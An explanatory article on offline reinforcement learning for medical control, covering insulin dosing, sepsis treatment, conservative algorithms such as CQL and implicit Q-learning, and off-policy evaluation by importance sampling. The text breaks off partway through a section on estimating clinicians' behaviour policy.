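# Offline reinforcement learning for medical control and its failures

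## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why is it used in medicine?

Offline reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning that learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed set of recorded decisions and their outcomes. Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions in which each decision changes the situation for the next, and it searches for the rule with the best total result over time. Most of its methods search by trial and error, but the offline form uses only records collected before training, and nobody acts on the rule until training is over. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. Medical researchers have applied it to insulin, electrical brain stimulation, prosthetic limbs, and fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection).

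### An insulin pump as a decision problem

People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and an algorithm uses the sensor's readings to set the dose. Together these form a closed-loop device, which measures the body and adjusts its own action without a clinician approving each step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) describes the pump's task as a reinforcement learning problem for simulated patients, using all the basic terms.

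The *state* is the description of the patient that the algorithm uses to make a decision. Here it consists of the current glucose reading, eight earlier readings at half-hour intervals, and estimates of how much injected insulin and carbohydrate from recent meals are still active. The *action* is the dose of background insulin, which the algorithm sets every three minutes. The *reward* is the score for that step. Emerson and colleagues took it from a formula for clinical risk that gives the best score near the middle of the healthy range (70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre) and penalises low glucose more heavily than high, because low glucose is the more immediate danger. The formula penalises a reading of 70 about as much as one of 280.

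An insulin dose that produces good glucose readings at ten in the evening can produce a dangerous one at two in the morning, so the goal is to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) used real patients' records from Diabeloop, the pump-software company that employs them, and set γ to 0.99 with a step every five minutes. With these settings, a reading eight hours ahead has more than a third of the weight of the present one, and eight hours is close to the longest time that a meal or dose acts.

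A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the recorded actions. For Emerson and colleagues, it was a standard controller with random noise added to vary the data. The controller computes the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. In the Diabeloop records, the behaviour policy combines the company's algorithm, settings that patients could adjust, doses that patients changed or ordered themselves, and periods when the sensor or pump had lost its connection. In a hospital, it is the unwritten practice of many doctors and nurses.

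The last term is the *value function*, written Q. For a given state and action, Q is the estimated return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 and falling two hours after dinner. Q gives an estimated return for each possible dose. The simplest way to turn these estimates into a policy is to choose the dose with the highest one, so the quality of the policy depends on how accurate the estimates are.

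### The Markov assumption

Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely cited tutorial, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The Markov assumption is that once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

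A single glucose reading does not satisfy the Markov assumption, because a reading of 150 calls for a different dose when glucose is rising than when it is falling. Designers therefore include some history in the state, but it is harder to say how much they need. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, applied two statistical tests to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Both tests rejected the assumption when the state held one, two or three hours of data, and neither rejected it at four. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) used a different method on records from the same public collection and selected two hours. Shi also trained a policy at each length and estimated its return on patients held out of training: −90.82 with one hour of history, −57.53 with two, −52.57 with four, and between about −55 and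 −65 with anything longer. Most of the gain came from adding the second hour, and six patients are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences. Pump designers have not agreed on a length either. Emerson and colleagues used four hours of readings, while Beolet and colleagues got their best results with one hour, along with estimates of active insulin and undigested carbohydrate.

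A longer patient history can't supply information that nobody recorded. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026), which presents a dataset of insulin infusions in intensive care, gives the example of what a clinician sees at the bedside. The patient's true condition is hidden, and the record contains noisy measurements of it, taken at irregular times. Theorists call this kind of problem a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the learner has to infer the state from observations. A policy that treats the medical record as the full state is therefore using an approximation.

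### Online, off-policy, offline, and plain imitation

Reinforcement learning methods differ in where their data come from. In *online* learning, the current policy acts and the learner repeatedly updates it from the results. *Off-policy* learning can also use data from other policies, such as earlier versions of the current one, but it usually keeps collecting more. *Offline* learning uses a fixed dataset collected by a behaviour policy, which may be unknown. An off-policy algorithm can run offline with a small change in code that fills its memory with hospital records and sets the number of new trials to zero. Levine and colleagues warn that many algorithms that handle old data well while still collecting new data learn poorly when they cannot collect more.

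Imitation is easy to confuse with offline reinforcement learning because it also learns from a fixed record. An imitating policy, or *behavioural clone*, predicts what the clinician did. It needs no reward and cannot distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Frost and Harris trained one on their intensive care data. Its doses differed from the clinicians' by 0.61 units per hour on average, and it predicted fairly reliably when they would stop an infusion. These results show that it copied the clinicians well, but not whether the clinicians were right.

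Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded outcomes as well as decisions, so it can in principle favour the better decisions and combine them into a sequence that no single clinician followed. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that it can significantly outperform imitation under certain conditions, including noisy data and infrequent rewards. Medical records have both. But the experiments used robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, where researchers can run the finished policy and measure its score.

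### Why medicine learns from records

The first reason is that online learning can injure patients. An online learner has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, especially early in training. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partly trained policy, and say it is hard to ask clinicians to accept even a fully trained one. Emerson and colleagues report that two earlier online methods needed 1,530 and 7,000 days of simulated data to learn a personal insulin dosing policy; 7,000 days is over 19 years. In their own simulations, the online method they used for comparison drove glucose below 10 or above 1,000 in 13.3% of test runs, and they count a run that reaches either level as a complete failure. Earlier studies reported better results for online learning partly because they tested the best policy that appeared during training. Emerson and colleagues tested the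 last one, arguing that a pump that keeps adapting to its wearer would be running its latest policy.

A learner can instead make its mistakes on simulated patients, as it has in most pump research. Beolet and colleagues object that a flexible policy will learn the simulator's errors along with its physiology. They point to a published policy that kept background insulin low while glucose stayed above 225 after a meal. They suspect it had learned from a simulator in which glucose always comes down by itself, and in a real person the same behaviour could leave glucose high for hours. Their employer sells a pump algorithm and holds the data they recommend using, but the objection has merit regardless.

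Meanwhile, the records already exist. Diabeloop's system had more than 10,000 users when Beolet and colleagues wrote, and some had worn it for over two years. Frost and Harris built their dataset from a hospital database in about twelve minutes on a laptop. By contrast, a clinical trial with even a few hundred patients takes years. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists clinical trials first among the settings where collecting new data is costly, slow or high-stakes.

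*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in health care as usually an offline problem. Phone apps that prompt people to walk more are an exception. They have learned online, through trials that randomise each message, because a badly timed message does little harm.

An offline learner cannot discover its mistakes by trying actions and seeing the results. Suppose the pump records contain four evenings on which a patient took an unusually large dose at a glucose of 250, and all four went well by luck. The value function will rate that dose highly. An online learner would try it, see glucose fall too far, and lower the estimate. An offline learner cannot try it, so the estimate stays too high. Such a mistake about rarely recorded actions is called extrapolation error, and the less the data contain of what the new policy would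 do, the larger the error can be. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats *coverage*, meaning how well the dataset contains the states and actions that a new policy would produce, as the central difficulty of the offline setting.

Levine and colleagues measure the loss from learning offline in a deliberately easy case, where the learner copies an ideal policy from perfect examples. If the copy errs in a fraction ε of the states in its training data and then runs for H steps, the best available guarantee on its expected number of errors grows with H²ε. The growth is this fast because one error can carry the patient into a state that the records do not contain, where further errors become likely. If the designers can run the copy and obtain the correct actions for the new states it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. A pump that acts every five minutes takes 288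 steps a day, so with one error per thousand states, Hε is about 0.3 errors a day and H²ε is about 83. These are worst-case bounds, and a real pump might make far fewer errors.

### Advice to a clinician and control by a device

Medical policies of this kind have two main uses. Some would advise a clinician, who makes the final decision, on how fast to run an insulin infusion in intensive care or how much fluid to give in sepsis. Others would directly control a device, such as an insulin pump, a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease or a powered prosthetic knee. Because both groups include insulin dosing, the two uses can be compared for the same drug.

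| | Infusion in intensive care (advice) | Pump at home (direct control) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who carries out the decision | A clinician | The pump |
| When decisions fall | At each blood glucose measurement, irregularly | Every five minutes |
| Size of the dataset | 376,310 decisions, 12,209 patients | 6.9 million steps, 100 patients |
| Average per patient | About 31 decisions | About 69,000 steps |
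| Source | Frost and Harris | Beolet and colleagues |

The pump dataset has many more steps than the intensive care data but far fewer people. Tens of thousands of readings from one person make it feasible to tune a policy to that person, but the sample for judging whether a policy suits someone new is closer to 100 people. Intensive care data cover many patients with only a few dozen decisions each, so a policy has to learn almost everything by comparing patients who may differ in ways the records don't capture. In sepsis the decisions are even sparser, because researchers have commonly grouped the records into four-hour blocks.

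Human correction also works differently. A clinician can accept, change, delay or ignore advice, and Zhao points out that the patient's treatment therefore results from a joint policy, part human and part machine. This safeguard is limited because people come to trust a system too readily or stop reading its alerts. It also helps only if the clinician can recognise bad advice, which is hard when the harm from a dose of fluid appears hours later.

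A device that acts on its own leaves less room for people to correct its mistakes. Diabeloop's patients changed 1.4% of the meal doses that the algorithm suggested, and nobody reviews a background dose every five minutes through the night. A prosthetic knee has to set its resistance within a stride, and a wrong setting can cause a fall before the wearer can respond. Designers therefore have to build in safeguards beforehand. In their main experiments, Beolet and colleagues capped the learned policy at 10 units of insulin per hour, left announced meals to a conventional calculator, and stopped all insulin whenever the recent trend pointed to low glucose within the hour. Even with these limits, they tested the policy only on simulated patients and recorded data. Under Zhao's rule, more immediate and less reversible actions should require more evidence, so devices that act quickly and without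 human review should require the most.

Anyone who proposes using an offline policy, whether at the bedside or in a pump, has to answer three questions. How can a policy learned entirely from past decisions improve on them? What gaps, hidden causes or processing errors in the data could raise the policy's score without helping patients? And how can anyone tell, before the policy is used on a patient, whether it is a real improvement or only exploits these flaws?

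## How does a policy improve on recorded decisions without trying anything new?

An offline learner can improve on recorded decisions because it scores each one separately from the episode in which it occurred. A patient who did badly may have received three good doses and one bad one, and another patient's record may show a dose that works better in the situation where the bad one was given. The Bellman equation lets the learner combine the two records. It also produces large errors where records are sparse, and the algorithms that medical researchers now use are designed mainly to limit those errors.

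### The Bellman equation and fitted Q-iteration

An action's value has two parts: the immediate reward, and the value of the state that the action leads to. For the best possible policy, this gives the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. E is an average over the possible next states, since the same dose does not always have the same effect. Because Q appears on both sides, the learner solves the equation by repetition. It starts with any guess for Q, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. Each step is called a *Bellman backup* because it carries value back from a state to the one before it. When γ is below 1, every backup multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single solution.

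An exact backup requires the probability of every possible next state, which nobody knows for a patient. *Fitted Q-iteration*, which Levine and colleagues trace to two papers of 2005, uses recorded steps instead:

1. Cut the records into steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state.
2. Set Q to zero everywhere.
3. For every recorded step, compute a target: the reward plus γ times the highest current estimate among the actions possible in the next state. For the last step of an episode, the target is the reward alone.
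4. Fit a regression model, such as a set of decision trees or a neural network, to predict the target from the state and action. This model is the new Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle. The policy then chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state.

The regression averages over the outcomes of similar steps and uses that average in place of the unknown probabilities. After one pass, Q predicts only the next reward, and each further pass extends the prediction by one step. If a pump acts every five minutes, it takes nearly a hundred passes before the value of a dose reflects glucose eight hours later. Most recent methods update a neural network in small steps instead of refitting it on each pass. Levine and colleagues note that the usual proofs of convergence do not cover these shortcuts, although large networks generally converge in practice.

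Replacing the maximum with the value of the action that a particular policy would choose gives the value of that policy. Policy iteration alternates between calculating these values and changing the policy to choose the actions with the highest values. Engineers have applied it to a prosthetic knee.

### Joining two records

Suppose the data contain two patients. Patient A starts with high glucose, gets a small dose of insulin and reaches a middle state. A then gets no dose and has a bad outcome, which scores 0. Patient B starts with low glucose, gets no dose and reaches the same middle state. B then gets a small dose and has a good outcome, which scores 1. No other step earns a reward, and γ is 1.

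| Recorded step | Q after pass 1 | Q after pass 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: high glucose, small dose | 0 | 1 |
| A: middle state, no dose | 0 | 0 |
| B: low glucose, no dose | 0 | 1 |
| B: middle state, small dose | 1 | 1 |

In the first pass, only B's last step has a target above zero. In the second, the target for A's first dose becomes 1, because that dose led to the middle state, where the highest estimate is now 1 as a result of B's last step. A third pass changes nothing. The resulting policy gives a small dose at high glucose and another small dose in the middle state. Neither patient received this sequence of doses, but if the estimates are right, it would have given A a good outcome.

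A behavioural clone would not find it. The data contain one choice of each kind in the middle state, so the clone would give the dose half the time, and patients who started high would average 0.5. Keeping only the successful episodes would also fail, because it would discard A's record and leave no example of what to do when glucose is high.

Researchers call this joining *stitching*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) examined how much it matters by comparing methods that run many backups with simpler ones that estimate the value of the recorded behaviour and improve on it once. The simpler methods did well when simulated robots had to learn to walk or run, but very poorly in mazes where the robot had to combine parts of several bad routes.

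The joined course depends on the middle state being the same for both patients. If A's glucose was falling when it reached the middle range and B's was rising, the dose that helped B could lower A's glucose to a dangerous level. The Markov assumption is that the state description captures every such difference. If it omits the trend, even accurate records can produce a harmful policy. The estimate of 1 is also based on a single patient, who may have done well by chance.

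Joining can only use steps that somebody has already taken. Levine and colleagues say that if the data contain no steps leading to high rewards, it may be impossible to discover them. They also say they know of no useful general test for whether a dataset is sufficient. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this limit with vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians rarely gave them to patients who did not currently meet the criteria for sepsis, so in many states the learner had no basis for recommending them.

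### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the middle state also offers a large dose of two units, while the small dose is one unit. No patient received the large dose there, but the regression model still produces an estimate for it. A straight line through 0 for no insulin and 1 for one unit gives 2 for two units, which is twice the best return anyone can achieve. The real result might be dangerously low glucose. The learner selects the large dose because its estimate is highest, and on the next pass the target for A's first dose also rises to 2. A neural network can fit more complicated curves, but the records still contain no outcome for the large dose in that state.

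Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, traced extrapolation errors like this one to three causes. The data may contain nothing close to the action. They may contain too few examples of an action whose results vary by chance. Even with enough data, the network fits best for the states and actions that were most common under the behaviour policy, which may not be the ones most common under the new policy.

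These errors can go in either direction, but taking the maximum favours the ones that are too high. Suppose ten doses are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. The learner uses that largest estimate to compute the target for the previous step, so the overestimate carries back. If that step also has ten doses with errors of their own, the overestimate there averages about 3.1 when γ is 0.99, and about 4.6 one step earlier. Over a very long episode it approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.99), or 154. Real errors are neither independent nor equal in size, so these figures only illustrate how the overestimate builds up.

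Uneven coverage makes the choice of action worse. Suppose thousands of records bring the estimated values of nine doses to almost exactly 0, while the tenth dose has so few records that the error in its estimate still has a standard deviation of 1. The learner will choose the tenth dose about half the time, and each time its estimate will be too high. The policy therefore favours the treatments with the least evidence. Liu and colleagues had 335,703 recorded steps for 200 patient states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. That averages about 56 steps for each of the 6,000 estimates, but most patients received no vasopressor, so many of the estimates had few examples or none.

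An online learner would correct these overestimates by trying the doses, so they can even help it explore, but an offline learner cannot correct them this way. Fujimoto and colleagues isolated this difference in a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot. They trained two learners with the same algorithm on the same growing set of records, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did far worse in every trial. In another test, they gave the offline learner a million steps from an expert controller. It soon began choosing actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

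The problem also occurs outside robotics and with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested standard algorithms on fixed records from Atari games, where the actions are a short list of joystick moves, and found that the algorithms scored below the policy that had produced the records.

### Restricting the choice to recorded actions

Between 2018 and 2021, several conservative methods were published that researchers still use or compare new methods with. Most were tested mainly on simulated robots, often using D4RL, a public collection of datasets.

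*Batch-constrained Q-learning*, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper, changes one part of the backup. The maximum covers only actions that the data contain for the next state:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ recorded in state s′

In the example, the rule excludes the large dose because nobody gave it in the middle state, and the value of A's first dose returns to 1. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this rule finds the best policy that stays within the data, and that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof requires complete episodes, which medical records can supply. It also requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true of patients. When results vary, an exact estimate may require unlimited data.

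Patients' measurements rarely repeat exactly, so the practical version considers actions like those recorded in similar states. It trains a second network to propose these actions, adjusts each proposal slightly and picks the one with the highest Q. In the robot tests, it matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. It beat the behaviour policy by a wide margin on a dataset from an expert controller made to act at random 30% of the time. Plain imitation did best on expert data without this added randomness.

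*Implicit Q-learning*, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, is stricter, because it never computes the value of an unrecorded action while it learns Q. It introduces a second function, V(s), for the value of a state, and fits V to the recorded actions by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. When τ is 0.5, V is the ordinary average of the recorded actions' values. When τ is 0.9, the penalty for setting V too low is nine times the penalty for setting it too high by the same amount, so V moves up towards the value of the best recorded action. Statisticians call the result an expectile. In the middle state, where the recorded values are 0 and 1 in equal numbers, V equals τ. The target for Q is r + γV(s′), so at τ = 0.9 the value of A's first dose is 0.9.

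The method uses two functions, Q and V, to avoid rewarding luck. If it took an upper expectile over outcomes, one patient who recovered by chance would make a poor treatment look good. Q therefore averages over outcomes, and only V favours the better actions. The method then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). With β at 3, the small dose in the middle state gets about 20 times the weight of no dose, so the policy gives the small dose about 95% of the time.

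Kostrikov and colleagues proved that as τ approaches 1, the method recovers the best values that the recorded actions allow, if Q and V fit the data without error. With few records, chance still affects the averages, so a high τ can select an unusual dose that went well by luck. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting τ too high reduced the method's total return by 16.2%.

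### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Other methods leave every action available but make unfamiliar ones less attractive. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this by changing how the learner fits Q. Their most common version minimises

α · average[ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ · average[ (Q − target)² ]

The first term is a penalty, and α sets its strength. The second is the ordinary regression from fitted Q-iteration. The sum in the penalty runs over all the actions in a state, and its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher value than the recorded ones. In the middle state, with values of 0, 1 and 2 for no dose, a small dose and the unrecorded large dose, the penalty is about 1.9. If the value of the large dose falls to 0, the penalty drops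 to about 1.05. The penalty pushes the value of the large dose down and the values of both recorded choices up.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value from exceeding its true value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so estimates for individual recorded actions can still be too high. The main proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in every state and that the learner can represent Q exactly. With more data, a smaller α is enough.

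Kumar and colleagues reported returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many benchmark tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes they made to the program, such as a period of imitation before the main training. When Fujimoto and Gu (2021) removed those changes in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, performance fell sharply on many tasks.

Fujimoto and Gu then tried the simplest remedy they could find. They took TD3, a standard online algorithm for continuous actions, and added a term for imitation, or *behaviour cloning*. The policy π maximises the average of

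λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the weight on value. Apart from rescaling the state measurements, this takes a change to one line of code. It matched the best methods of the time on the D4RL robot tasks in less than half the computing time, and *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a de facto standard for comparison.

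The method assumes that distance from the recorded action is a good measure of risk. In the middle state, the recorded doses are 0 and 1 unit, and the faulty straight line gives each dose a value equal to its number of units. The formula gives a dose of (1 + λ)/2 units. At λ = 1 this is one unit, the dose that worked. At λ = 3 it is two units, the dose that nobody tried. At λ = 0 it is half a unit, the average of the two patients' doses, which neither received. This would matter in a hospital where half the clinicians treat a condition aggressively and half leave it untreated, because the average may be a treatment that none of them would choose.

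The remaining approach builds a simulator from the records. Its best-known version is model-based offline policy optimisation, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. It first fits a model that predicts the next state and reward. Then it starts from recorded states, simulates short courses of treatment under the current policy, and trains the policy on real and simulated steps together. Because the model becomes less reliable further from the data, the method reduces the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

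r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error. The methods above evaluate unfamiliar actions only in recorded states, while this one can also simulate and penalise states that are not in the records. The policy can therefore take a few uncertain steps if they lead to a large gain. MOReL, a similar method from the same year, ends the simulation when uncertainty passes a threshold.

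Yu and colleagues proved that the penalised return never exceeds the true return if u is at least as large as the model's real error for every state and action. Nobody can check that condition for patients. In practice the method estimates u from the variance that the models predict, and several models trained on the same records can all predict low variance and still be wrong. The main version of the proof also uses a very large λ. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 on the proof's scale cancels nearly all of the largest possible reward for a step, so researchers tune λ instead.

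Later results with this method are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the penalty to train policies for real robots, but *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that the method often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include it.

Fujimoto and Gu also found that every offline algorithm they tested, including their own, produced policies whose performance varied widely between episodes and between nearby stopping points in training. A trained online policy performed about equally well from one episode to the next. They suspect that the offline policies reach states that the data do not cover. In medicine, a policy could perform well on average but fail badly for some patients, and most benchmark results report only the average.

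### Geometric pessimism on sepsis records

A recent medical comparison adds a penalty to implicit Q-learning. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, argues that implicit Q-learning has no way to detect that a recorded action is isolated from the rest of the data. The proposed remedy, *geometric pessimism*, represents each recorded state and action as a point and measures its average distance from the ten nearest points. The 30% of points with the closest neighbours keep their full reward. The rest lose an amount that grows with a standardised distance U beyond that threshold:

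new reward = r − λ′ · max(0, U)

The weight λ′ also increases with distance, from half a base value to twice that value. At U = 1 the penalty is 1.25 times the base value, and at U = 3 it is about 4.9 times. The program computes all penalties before training, so they add almost nothing to the training time.

Wanjari first tested the method on three simulated robots, with five training runs for each. On the hopping robot, the average score rose from 80.1 to 98.9, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 21.8 to 5.3. The gain in the average is a little under two standard errors, so the evidence for it is suggestive. Scores on the other two robots did not clearly differ.

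The medical test used sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The policies chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose.

| Measure | Implicit Q-learning | With geometric penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.68% | 64.16% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last few steps | 75.02% | 86.39% |
| Agreement on extreme actions | 98.42% | 97.86% |
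| Estimated gain over the clinicians' actions | −0.0169 | +0.0138 |

Wanjari concludes that ordinary implicit Q-learning mostly copied clinicians while the new version improved on them safely, but the results do not establish an improvement. The estimated gain is the Q of the policy's action minus the Q of the clinician's action, and both come from the learner under test. Overestimating the value of the policy's choices would raise this figure just as a better treatment would. Wanjari did not use a separate method to estimate how patients would have fared.

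The agreement figures are also inconclusive. Wanjari treats lower agreement across all steps as a sign of improvement and higher agreement in the last steps as a sign of safety. But the last steps include those of patients who died, and matching the treatment those patients received does not show that the treatment was right. Wanjari also did not run conservative Q-learning or a behavioural clone on the sepsis data, so it is unclear how close either policy came to plain imitation.

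The method also comes with a proof that its estimates cannot exceed the true values, but the proof does not apply to the program that produced the results. The proof subtracts a penalty from Q based on an action's distance from the nearest recorded action, which is zero for recorded actions. The program instead subtracts penalties from the rewards of recorded actions. Lowering the value of isolated records is still a reasonable way to limit the influence of a few patients who did well by chance, but the sepsis experiment doesn't test whether it does so.

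### How conservative should a policy be?

Each method has at least one setting that moves the policy between imitation and free pursuit of the highest estimate.

| Method | Closer to the recorded behaviour | Freer to depart from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | One proposed action, no adjustment | Many proposals, large adjustments |
| Conservative Q-learning | High α | Low α |
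| Implicit Q-learning | β near 0 | High β, with τ near 1 |
| TD3 with behaviour cloning | Low λ | High λ |
| Learned model with uncertainty penalty | High λ | Low λ |

If training is not conservative enough, the policy exploits errors in Q, as TD3 with behaviour cloning did when λ = 3 led it to the untried dose. Too much conservatism makes the policy reproduce what the clinicians did. A hospital might accept this as a way to make care more consistent, but behaviour cloning alone would do the same job much more simply.

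How closely a policy should stay to the recorded decisions depends on their quality. It loses little by staying close to those of skilled and consistent clinicians. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested conservative Q-learning on mixtures of expert and random behaviour by two simulated robots, and its performance fell as the random share rose. The penalty grows as the policy departs from the recorded mixture, even when the policy is only dropping the random actions. Hospital records also mix good and bad decisions, but clinicians do not act at random, so the loss there could be smaller.

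Robot researchers can find a good setting for conservatism by running policies trained at several values and keeping the best. Fujimoto and Gu point out that offline learning is meant to avoid such trials. A hospital would have to choose the setting from the records alone, and the learner's Q cannot guide the choice because low conservatism inflates it.

No setting can correct for a cause that is missing from the record. If doctors gave more of a drug to patients who looked more ill, and nobody recorded how ill they looked, the drug will appear harmful however many examples the data contain. Liu and colleagues found this kind of bias against treatment when patients of different severity were grouped into one state. They could reduce it by regrouping the patients because their data included measurements of severity.

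## How can a policy's results be estimated before anyone uses it?

In off-policy evaluation, researchers estimate how a new policy would perform using episodes that clinicians or an older controller produced. Each record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Where the new policy would have chosen a different treatment, researchers have to estimate its outcome either from patients who received it or from a model that predicts its effect. Importance sampling and its weighted version use those patients' outcomes, fitted Q evaluation uses a model, and doubly robust estimation uses both.

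### Reweighting recorded episodes

*Importance sampling* gives each recorded episode a weight, which is the product over its steps of

π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action, and μ(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes it. An episode that the new policy would produce twice as often as the clinicians did therefore counts twice. With n episodes, weights w and returns G, the estimate is

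V = (1/n) · Σ wG

This estimate is exactly right on average over many possible datasets if the behaviour probabilities are correct, the state includes everything that affected both treatment and outcome, and clinicians sometimes took each action that the policy takes.

Even when all three hold, a single dataset can give a very poor estimate. Suppose the new policy always takes an action that clinicians took 20% of the time.

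| Decisions per episode | Matching episodes expected in 1,000 | Weight of each match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 9,765,625 |

All other episodes have a weight of zero. With three decisions, the estimate depends on about eight patients, though the exact number varies by chance. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, and 11 patients match and all survive, the estimate is 1.375, which is higher than any policy could achieve. With ten decisions, almost certainly no patient matches, and the estimate is then 0 however good the policy is.

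Errors of this kind occur with real sepsis data. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applied several estimators to a treatment policy learned from the data of 19,275 intensive care patients. Every possible return lay between −100 and 100, but the unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

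V = Σ wG / Σ w

The result is an average of recorded returns, so it cannot leave their range, but it is biased when the sample is small. If only one episode has any weight, for example, that weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's return. The bias disappears as the data grow. One refinement weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in glucose control, where every step has a reward, but not in sepsis, where the only reward usually comes at the end.

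The weighted version can also favour a bad policy. Suppose 800 patients are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 200 are severely ill and 60% of them die, so overall mortality is 16%. Clinicians treat all the severely ill patients but leave some of the mildly ill ones untreated. The data therefore don't show what would happen to severely ill patients without treatment. When the estimator evaluates a policy of never treating anyone, it uses only the untreated mild patients and estimates mortality at about 5%. Gottesman and colleagues found this effect in their records, where never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to outperform every other policy, including the clinicians' own. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, a 2021 sepsis paper, omitted off-policy evaluation partly for this reason.

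### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted episodes that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Eight matches with a weight of 125 each have an effective sample size of 1,000² / (8 × 125²) = 8. Unequal weights reduce it further. If 99 episodes have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 3.9, even though all 100 contribute.

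Gottesman and colleagues held out 3,855 patients to test their learned policy, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. The effective sample size can't exceed that number. These patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the clinicians and the policy to disagree. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients.

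A common remedy is to soften the policy before evaluating it. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes a typical version, which gives the policy's chosen action a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% among the others. Every episode then has some weight, but the effective sample size may barely change. With 25 actions, a step where the clinician agreed with the policy gets about 2,400 times the weight of a step where they disagreed, assuming clinicians took both actions equally often. A policy that recommends several acceptable treatments and lets the clinician choose would help more, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest that this may be desirable anyway.

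### Estimating what clinicians would have done

The weights also depend on μ, which nobody knows for a hospital, so researchers estimate it with a model that predicts the clinicians' actions. Even if the model correctly predicts the most likely action, its probabilities must also be *calibrated*. For example, clinicians should have taken an action in about 20% of the cases where the model gave it a 20% chance.

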